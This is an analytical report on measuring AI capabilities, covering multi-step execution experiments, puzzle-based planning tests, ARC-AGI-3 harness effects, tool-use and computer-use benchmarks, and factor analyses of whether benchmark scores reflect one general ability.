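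### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues measured execution separately by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. The knowledge was a dictionary in the prompt that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. The plan was a series of words, given one per turn. The model only had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total after those two turns is −18.

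The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although a one-turn test would hardly have distinguished them.

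Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant. This is the opposite of the falling risk that Hamilton inferred. The two results come from very different tasks, but the experiment is more direct evidence because it measured accuracy at different stages of the same task.

Sinha and colleagues considered two causes. The growing text might have made the task harder, or the models might have been influenced by their own earlier mistakes. To separate these, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text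 in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

Training models to reason stopped self-conditioning, though making them larger did not. With written reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. They also worked through each turn without seeing their reasoning from earlier ones. Removing the earlier turns helped non-reasoning models too, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

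In a further test, models received many words at once and had to give the sum in a single turn. The researchers searched for the largest number of words at which a model was still right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters. The results with written reasoning were far higher:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
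|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, carried out over 100 steps. Reasoning training therefore improved execution as well as mathematics scores. But the gap between two models in execution can differ from their gap in task length. GPT-5 could carry out five times as many steps as Claude Sonnet 4, while its horizon on METR's tasks was only about twice that of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's larger model of the same generation.

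These results come from testing 2025 models on an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues consider progress on this task necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks, where several plans may work and a model can often undo a mistake. A model can split a long sum into parts, so 2,176 additions are not 2,176 steps that each depend on the last.

### Puzzles that get longer as they get harder

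A failure is harder to interpret when the model is not given a plan. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested models on puzzles that can be made harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people crossing a river. It compared reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model, which the study interpreted as a fundamental limit that reasoning training only delays.

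A collapse need not mean that a model has stopped understanding the puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. A model that knows the method perfectly but gets only 99.9% of moves right would have these chances of a flawless solution:

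| Disks | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 14 | 16,383 | less than 0.00001% |

This looks like a sudden collapse when plotted against the number of disks, although the model is exactly as good at each move as before. Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's results this way, arguing that the models evidently knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many steps before going wrong.

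*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human co-author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes three other objections. Some solutions were too long for the models' output limits. Some of the puzzles had no solution. And the length of a solution is a poor guide to difficulty, because the Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but little thought about each one, while another puzzle may need only a few moves but a long search to find them.

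The output limit can stop even a model that makes no mistakes. At 10 tokens per move, solving a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes more than 300,000 tokens. A program that prints the moves would need only a few lines. Writing it would show that the model knows the method, but not that it can write out every move itself.

These objections undermine the claim of a fundamental limit on reasoning, but they do not show that the models plan well. A model that goes wrong early in a puzzle with a short solution has probably failed to find a plan. To distinguish failures to find a plan from failures to carry one out, a test would have to vary the difficulty of finding a solution separately from the number of moves, and include only solvable puzzles.

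### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test of planning, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach the goal. Humans can solve every game. The score depends on how many games a model solves and how many actions it needs compared with human players. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

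Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast, but not all at once. The benchmark's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, gave the best score in March 2026 as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, ARC Prize published a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. By September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra on the standard harness and 99.9% on another.

The two September scores differ because of what the model could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The Provider Adapter, ARC Prize's second harness, keeps the reasoning and summarises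 long histories instead of cutting them off.

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | reasoning kept, history summarised | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | semi-private | standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | semi-private | Provider Adapter | 98.6% |
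| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its own models, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself and also found a large effect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, a large improvement that the change of harness cannot explain.

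Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. *The Horizon Gap* distinguishes between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether information persists between steps. The Provider Adapter mainly changed the last of these, so the model played the same games without having to reconstruct its plan before each move.

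Astra partly made up for the loss on the standard harness by writing better notes. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the order of its next moves. A 62.7% score on this harness therefore reflects skill at note-taking as well as planning.

### What a jump means for a smooth trend

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores seems hard to reconcile with steady growth in task length, but how hard depends on the curve relating success rate to task length. If the time horizon doubled every 89 days, it would have grown about fourfold between March and September. With METR's average slope of 0.6, that growth would raise a success rate of 0.5% to only about 1.6%. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the same growth would raise it to 27%, because the chance of success becomes its fourth root when the failure rate falls to a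 quarter.

A smooth improvement can therefore produce a sharp jump in scores on tasks where a mistake at any of many steps can cause failure. Even so, assuming a constant failure rate, a score of 62.7% would require the horizon to have grown about elevenfold in six months, or roughly three and a half doublings. This estimate is rough because ARC-AGI-3 scores are not success rates, but it suggests that models improved faster on these games than on METR's tasks.

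ARC Prize's findings give a reason to expect jumps in scores. Once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize staff had predicted that models would need far more actions even when they won. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. If understanding the rules is the main obstacle and many of the games are about equally hard to understand, a modest gain in that ability could take a model from winning almost none of them to winning most.

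ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability. The scores alone cannot prove that, because a gradual gain could produce the same pattern. But they do show that a smooth curve can be a very poor proxy for a particular kind of planning. In March, a forecaster who applied METR's average slope to the 0.5% score would have expected Astra to fail almost every game.

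## Tool use and computer use

Tool use covers three different skills: writing a correct call to a program, helping a customer within a company's rules, and operating a browser or desktop. METR's suite mostly involves the first. Models work on its tasks by running Python code and typed commands, and Kwa and colleagues note that none of the tasks needs a mouse or cooperation with another person. If the other two skills still improved at the same pace as the length of tasks models can complete, overlap between the tests' tasks could not fully explain the similar trends.

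### Three skills and their tests

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests the first skill. Suppose a weather program has a function that takes a city and a temperature unit, and a user asks how warm Paris is in Celsius. The model must pick that function and fill in both arguments. If no available function fits a request, the model must decline. The benchmark parses each call into a syntax tree, so it can check the structure and the type of each argument without running the call. *MAVEN* (2026) cautions that this check may miss whether a call makes sense in real use.

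Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, report that leading models were already excellent at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long-horizon reasoning. AIMS's *BFCL*, a page from a Stanford laboratory, lists the 4,133-item benchmark as not yet saturated, so models still differ in how well they do on the harder parts. But if models were already so good at single-turn calls in 2025, improvement at those calls cannot explain much of the growth in task length since then.

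The τ-bench family tests the second skill. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) added a telecom test in which an AI model plays a customer whose phone doesn't work. The agent can look up the customer's account, but only the customer can do things like turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to find the fault and talk the customer through the repair while following the company's policy. In June 2025, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of the tasks, o4-mini on 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 49%.

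When Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the customer's phone directly, success rates were about 20 points higher. Agents often knew the fix but failed to get the customer to carry it out. METR's time horizon doesn't measure how well an agent can guide someone else. The simulated customers also make critical errors, at a rate of 6% in telecom and 12% in the older retail test. If each critical error makes one conversation impossible to complete, no agent could score above 88% in retail.

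WebArena and OSWorld test the third skill. WebArena tasks take place on websites, where a model can read each page's structure as text. OSWorld shows the model a real desktop. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the original OSWorld has 369 tasks across Ubuntu, Windows and macOS, many of which involve more than one application. The median task takes a person about two minutes.

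### The command line

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that a model completes by typing commands, which makes it the tool-use benchmark closest to METR's suite. Its scores depend heavily on the harness. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists official results for version 2.0, in which Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42% with the WozCode harness and 90% with Vix. With the Mux harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58% and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 66%.

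At METR's average slope of 0.6, the difference between 42% and 90% equals about four doublings of the time horizon, or roughly a year of progress at METR's fastest estimated rate. The 42% score is suspicious, though, because the older Opus 4.6 scored 68% with WozCode, and a faulty submission is more likely than a 26-point loss of ability. *The Horizon Gap* argues that the harness is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete, although in earlier research on Terminal-Bench the choice of model mattered more on average.

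The benchmark has also changed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks and repaired them for version 2.1. In one task, the tests required the model to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, a requirement missing from the instructions. Other tasks had stopped working because the software packages or web pages they relied on had changed.

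Nineteen agents were run on both version 2.0 and version 2.1 of the benchmark. A line fitted to their scores predicts that an agent with 60% on 2.0 would score about 64.5% on 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness gained over seven points more than the line predicts, while the scores of the two weakest agents fell. On a chart that shows older models on 2.0 and newer ones on 2.1, some of the improvement would therefore come from repairs to the benchmark rather than from better models.

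Time limits also affect Terminal-Bench scores. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the limit, a 20-point gap between harnesses disappeared for GPT-5.4, and a 30-point gap shrank to five for GPT-5.4 mini. METR, by contrast, gave models enough computing power on its tasks for their performance to level off. A faster model could therefore score higher on Terminal-Bench without having a longer time horizon.

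### What failed runs reveal

The failed runs that Kwa and colleagues read provide more direct evidence that better tool use helps AI complete longer tasks. GPT-3 got the format of its tool calls wrong even after a reminder. GPT-4o sometimes used a separate command to write each line of a script, whereas o1-preview edited files efficiently. GPT-4 repeated failed actions in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. This improvement should help most on long tasks, where commands have more chances to fail.

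Premature abandonment, in which the model stopped partway and submitted either nonsense or a solution it had not checked, rose from 8 of GPT-4's failed runs to 16 of o1's. Much of this rise comes from how failures were counted rather than from a new weakness. Each failed run has only one label, so when one kind of failure becomes rare, the others make up a larger share. Leaving out repeated actions, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

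The fall in repeated actions is hard to attribute to chance. If the models failed in the same ways, two samples of this size would differ this much less than 1% of the time. But o1's failures came from harder tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

METR also ran o1 in a different harness because the model seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment. At each step, o1 proposed six commands, three of which ignored its current plan, then scored them all and ran the best. GPT-4 proposed only one command at each step in its harness. Comparing alternatives can help a model avoid repeating a mistake, so some of the improvement may come from the harness. Running both models on the same tasks in the same harness would show how much.

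### Why computer use lagged in 2025

METR's 2025 comparison found that the tasks AI could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use than in software, but their length was growing at a similar rate. Poor mouse control was one possible cause of the gap. OSWorld had reported that 75% of failed examples involved inaccurate clicks.

Even perfect clicking might not have closed the gap. Suppose a model scores 30% and accurate clicks would turn three quarters of its failures into successes. Its score would rise to 82.5%, which at a slope of 0.6 means a horizon 16 times as long, still well short of the gap of 40 to 100 times. This estimate is generous, because some of those attempts would have failed later for other reasons.

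Results on WebArena are further evidence that clicking errors don't fully explain the lag. Horizons there lagged by a similar amount, even though a model can read a page's structure as text instead of having to hit a small button on a screenshot. Inaccurate clicking probably lowered OSWorld scores, but models must also have had trouble working through websites and applications.

METR had to assume a slope for OSWorld, but this choice has little effect on the size of the gap, because scores near 50% give similar horizons at any reasonable slope. For example, a model that scores 40% on two-minute tasks has a horizon of 1.3 minutes at a slope of 0.6 and 1.6 minutes at a slope of 1.4.

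The growth rate depends much more on the slope. If scores on those tasks rose from 12% to 40% in a year, the horizon would have doubled every 4.5 months at the first slope and every 10.6 months at the second. The finding that computer use was far behind is therefore more reliable than the finding that it was growing as fast as software.

### Full completion and partial credit

By mid-2026, models could complete most of the short tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) cites a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original benchmark. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, released in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

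In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a guide to the company's portal, matches receipts against emails and bank records, and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The agent also has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint an agent reaches, while full completion requires all of them.

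| Model | Actions per turn | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The two scores can rank models differently and show different amounts of progress. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but well behind it on full completion. With one action per turn, full completion more than doubled from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, while partial credit rose by less than a fifth. Full completion is closer to METR's measure, which also counts each attempt as a success or a failure. However, it penalizes long tasks heavily, since missing one checkpoint out of 27 counts as a failure.

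Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. These errors, rather than clicking, were now the main obstacle. Agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Some of o1's failures were also unchecked submissions, which suggests that this weakness is not limited to desktop tasks.

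Computer use has also become harder to separate from programming. Code, file operations and calls to other programs made up 78% of GPT-5.5's activity, compared with about half of Claude Opus 4.7's, with the other half spent on the screen. A higher score on OSWorld 2.0 could therefore come from better programming rather than better use of a graphical interface.

Later studies are hard to compare with the June results. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent shell commands as well as a mouse and keyboard, while the main official tests relied mostly on the screen. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses an August version of the benchmark and reports on only the 82 tasks that run offline. A score above 20.6% in either study could come from the extra tools or the different tasks.

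### Equal growth and equal level

Two measures can grow at the same rate while one stays years behind the other. Suppose the software horizon starts at 100 minutes and doubles every four months, while the computer-use horizon starts at 2 minutes. The table shows what happens if the computer-use horizon doubles at the same pace or slightly faster.

| Time | Software | Computer use, doubling every 4 months | Computer use, doubling every 3 months |
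|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 year | 13 hours | 16 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 2 years | 107 hours | 2.1 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 3 years | 853 hours | 17 hours | 137 hours |

If the task lengths for software and computer use grow at the same rate, their lines on a logarithmic chart run parallel. Software stays 50 times (5.6 doublings) ahead, and computer use reaches any given length about 23 months later. Even if the length for computer use doubled every three months, it would gain only one doubling a year on software and take 5.6 years to catch up.

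The two OSWorld benchmarks allow a rough check of whether the real gap has closed. METR noted in 2025 that a second benchmark in the same domain would let researchers estimate the slope instead of assuming it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the benchmark whose tasks typically take two minutes and 20.6% on the one whose tasks typically take 1.6 hours. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope of 0.53, close to the 0.6 METR assumed, and a 50% horizon of about 17 minutes.

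Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, already had a software horizon of about 12 hours, more than 40 times as long as the computer-use horizon. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached a software horizon of 18 minutes in June 2024, two years before OSWorld 2.0 came out. This ratio and lag are close to what METR found in 2025, which suggests that computer-use horizons have grown about as fast as software horizons but remain much shorter.

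The estimate is based on the assumption that the two benchmarks differ only in task length, but they probably differ in other ways. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. If those tasks typically take half an hour, the same slope gives a horizon of about 6 minutes, which is less than a hundredth of the software horizon. With a horizon that short, the computer-use horizon may have grown more slowly than the software horizon since 2025.

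Either way, the gap was still large in June 2026. Those results predate GPT-6 Astra, whose jump on ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly scores on a multi-step test can change. A higher full-completion score for Astra on the same 108 tasks, with the same tools, would suggest the gap had narrowed only if it implied a larger gain than Astra made on software over the same period.

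## Whether one underlying capacity explains the scores

Computer use could lag years behind software even if both depended on the same capacity, because tasks on a screen may demand more of it. The argument from agreement depends on such a capacity existing, since its second premise is that measures that move together reflect one capacity. The usual evidence for this premise is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. That tendency is strong, but part of it comes from newer models being better at almost everything, and the rest has more than one possible cause.

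### How alike benchmarks rank models

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models. If n models each have a rank on two benchmarks, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result, ρ, is 1 if the orderings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. Suppose five models rank first to fifth in mathematics. In coding, the third-placed model drops to last and the two behind it each move up a place. The differences in rank are 0, 0, 2, 1 and 1, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 0.7.

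Epoch AI calculated this correlation for every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73, about the same as in the example. When it grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its method swap these two figures, but only this order fits its statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.) A coding benchmark therefore agrees with a mathematics benchmark almost as well as with another coding benchmark, as we would expect if a single ability explained the scores on both.

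The individual correlations are unreliable because some pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models. Two random orderings of five models would correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The benchmarks correlate even more strongly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, at a median of 0.90, but Epoch AI calculates the index from the same scores, so this is not independent evidence.

### Components and factors

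Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. Researchers usually rescale each benchmark first, so that its scores have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With 12 benchmarks, the total variance is then 12, and the analysis shows how much of it the best weighted sum, called the first component, can hold. If all p benchmarks correlate with one another at r, that share is

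(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

For 12 benchmarks, the first component explains 8% of the variance if they are unrelated and 81% if every pair correlates at 0.79. A dominant first component therefore adds little information beyond the fact that the correlations are high.

Rescaling also removes information about how fast each measure grew, so this kind of analysis cannot show that two measures grow at the same rate. Suppose that over two years the best models' task length goes from 10 to 80 to 640 minutes, while their reasoning depth goes from 3 to 6 to 12 steps. The logarithms of the two measures correlate perfectly and one component accounts for all the variance, even though task length doubles every four months and reasoning depth doubles only once a year.

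Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from. With one factor, a model's rescaled score on a benchmark is

z = λg + ε

Here g is the model's general ability, λ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and ε is everything specific to the benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks should be the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that component analysis has no term for ε. Its components include quirks such as a benchmark's wording or answer format, which factor analysis can separate out.

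Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components or factors to keep. They generate random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep a factor only if it explains more variance than its counterpart in nearly all the random datasets.

### A component that picks out Claude

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of the scores behind the index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI estimated each model's missing scores from the five models most similar to it, which probably strengthens whatever pattern already dominates the data.

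The first component explained about half the variance in scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. But the 12 benchmarks that accounted for 80% of its weight included no test of desktop use. Desktop-use tests had their largest weights in another, much weaker component, which was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis.

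| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight on the weaker component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | simulated office work | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | desktop use | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | desktop use | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| Video-MME | questions about videos | −0.35 |

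The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. The component is constructed to be independent of the general one, so a model's score on it reflects its balance of strengths rather than its overall capability.

Among models of equal general ability, those that were better at desktop use tended to be worse at research mathematics and vision. Epoch AI connects this with Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. If the pattern is real, how models rank on tool use does not reliably predict how they rank on mathematical reasoning, at least when their overall ability is similar.

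### How release dates inflate agreement

METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two models the same way. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises correlations for this reason. A benchmark that covers only recent models, such as Fiction.liveBench, could more easily rank them differently than METR does.

Four hypothetical models show how large the effect can be. They come out one year apart and take two tests, A and B.

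| Release year | Score on A | Score on B | A minus its trend | B minus its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.85 | +0.3 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.45 | −0.3 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.55 | −0.3 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.15 | +0.3 | +0.15 |

The scores on the two tests have a correlation of about 0.93 and a rank correlation of 1. On both tests, the best-fitting straight line rises by one point a year and predicts scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last two columns show the scores minus these predictions, and the correlation between them is zero. So a model that is unusually good for its date on A is no more likely than any other to be unusually good on B.

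This subtraction, called date adjustment, removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time. If a single ability explained the scores on both tests and rose at a perfectly steady pace, date adjustment would remove it completely. The tests may therefore share an ability even if their correlation disappears after the adjustment. A correlation that remains is good evidence that they share something besides a time trend.

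Even if a single ability explains the scores, adjusting for release date should lower the correlations somewhat, because it removes part of the variation in ability but none of the noise. Suppose ability accounts for 79% of the variance on each benchmark and noise for 21%, so the benchmarks correlate at 0.79. If release date explains half the variance in ability, the adjustment leaves 39.5 percentage points of the original variance from ability and 21 from noise, and the correlation drops to 0.65.

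### Date adjustment on a current leaderboard

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied date adjustment to recent models, using Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard. Artificial Analysis tests every model in the same harness, so differences between harnesses cannot distort the comparison. On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all 12 benchmarks that Zhu used.

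Four of the twelve benchmarks represent paid or agentic work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (a test of banking workflows). The other eight cover areas such as scientific knowledge, physics problems, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following. The twelve don't include METR's suite or SWE-bench Verified. Zhu's file records show that the hypotheses and thresholds were set about an hour before the data were captured.

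Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis, which compares the variance each component explains with what random data would produce, kept one factor. The first component accounted for 9.53 of the total variance of 12, above the random-data threshold of 1.79, while the second accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the largest was, because a single factor would hold all the common variance by definition. The largest factor held 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half the variation in its scores. Adjusting for release date reduced its share to 59.6%. This 14.9-point fall was just short of Zhu's threshold of 15, but its 95% interval runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall, so the data are also consistent with no change.

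One would expect a fall of about this size if the largest factor simply contains a time trend. The three factors had sizes of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, measured by their squared loadings. Halving the largest and leaving the others unchanged would lower its share to 59%.

The share also depends on how one prepares the data. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share was 90.2% before date adjustment and 24.1 points lower after it. A rank-based analysis gave an unadjusted share of 94.5%. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The more important result is that parallel analysis still kept one factor after date adjustment, so models that were good for their date on some benchmarks tended to be good for their date on others.

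### Whether agentic work has a factor of its own

Zhu had predicted that the four work benchmarks would form a separate factor once the scores were adjusted for date, but parallel analysis kept no second factor. Zhu extracted three factors anyway and found a pattern in the loadings, which the table gives for ten of the 12 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Agentic work | Academic knowledge | Physics and hard reasoning |
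|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience (broad knowledge) | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
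| CritPt (physics research problems) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The evidence for this apparent division between tool use, knowledge and reasoning is weak. The reasoning factor correlates at 0.67 with the agentic factor and 0.72 with the knowledge factor, so the three are far from separate. A test of broad knowledge also loads mainly on the agentic factor. The intervals for the loadings are wide too, such as 0.10 to 0.78 for τ²-Bench.

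On the other hand, parallel analysis could easily miss a modest separate ability. In the unadjusted scores, the first component leaves only 2.47 of the total variance for the other 11 components. A second component would need nearly two thirds of that to pass the threshold of 1.57. None did, so any separate ability for agentic work is small compared with what the benchmarks share, but one could still exist.

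### Predicting one benchmark from the others

In the other test, Zhu left out one benchmark and measured how well the remaining 11 predicted it. Zhu did this for each of the four work benchmarks, fitting the prediction on four fifths of the configurations and checking it on the rest, then rotating until every configuration had been used for checking. Each time, Zhu recalculated the factors without the configurations used for checking.

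| Basis of the prediction | Share of variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average score on the other 11 benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% | 0.43 |

The average score predicts much better than timing and scale do, so it reflects more than the shared time trend. Using three factors reduces the typical error by about another 9%. Mean squared error fell by 0.037, with an interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear for GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking, but uncertain for τ²-Bench.

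These gains come from ridge regression, a linear method that adds up weighted inputs. The elastic net, also linear, gave nearly the same result. But in two methods based on decision trees, which divide the models into groups by a series of cut-offs, using the three factors instead of the average score raised the mean squared error, by 0.23 with random forests and 0.18 with gradient boosting. Both tree methods also predicted less accurately than the linear methods from the average score alone, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods. The linear result is therefore more credible, but an advantage that depends on the method is not strong evidence that the scores reflect several abilities.

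With ridge regression, the extra factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by 0.048 on average, slightly more than for the four work benchmarks, so they were not specific to agentic work. Some of the gain may come from closely related benchmarks, since Zhu predicted Terminal-Bench 2.1 partly from Terminal-Bench Hard. Zhu did not run the stricter test of leaving out all four work benchmarks at once.

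The two tests can disagree because a new factor must explain a large share of the variance to pass parallel analysis, whereas even a small improvement in prediction can be statistically significant. Together, the results suggest one dominant dimension and some smaller differences between benchmarks.

One benchmark is only a rough proxy for another. Scores on 11 benchmarks together left about a fifth of the variance in the twelfth unexplained, and a single benchmark that correlates with another at 0.79 leaves about 38% unexplained. Zhu did not adjust the scores for release date in this test, so one benchmark would probably predict another less well among models released at the same time.

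Zhu recommends that people who build a new benchmark run two tests. The first removes the effect of release date from all the scores and checks whether the new benchmark forms a factor separate from the existing ones. The second checks whether several factors predict the new benchmark's scores better than the average score does. A benchmark that passes both tests measures something new. One that passes only the second shares finer structure with the existing benchmarks, and one that fails both mostly measures the same general progress as the existing ones.

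The same protocol could test whether METR's time horizon adds information beyond ordinary benchmark scores. However, it needs complete results for many models, and even Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data covered only 26 AI systems.

### Why studies count different numbers of factors

Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks. Developers of open models publish the models' sizes, so Kearns could adjust for size instead of date. The adjustment lowered the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Parallel analysis kept five factors before the adjustment and six after it.

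The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference between Kearns's results and Zhu's single factor. Scores on two of Kearns's tasks, which both involve looking up attributes in a list, correlated at 0.93. But scores on a task that involves judging whether statements about sports are plausible correlated at only 0.11 with scores on a logic puzzle about who is lying. Correlations that low allow for more than one factor.

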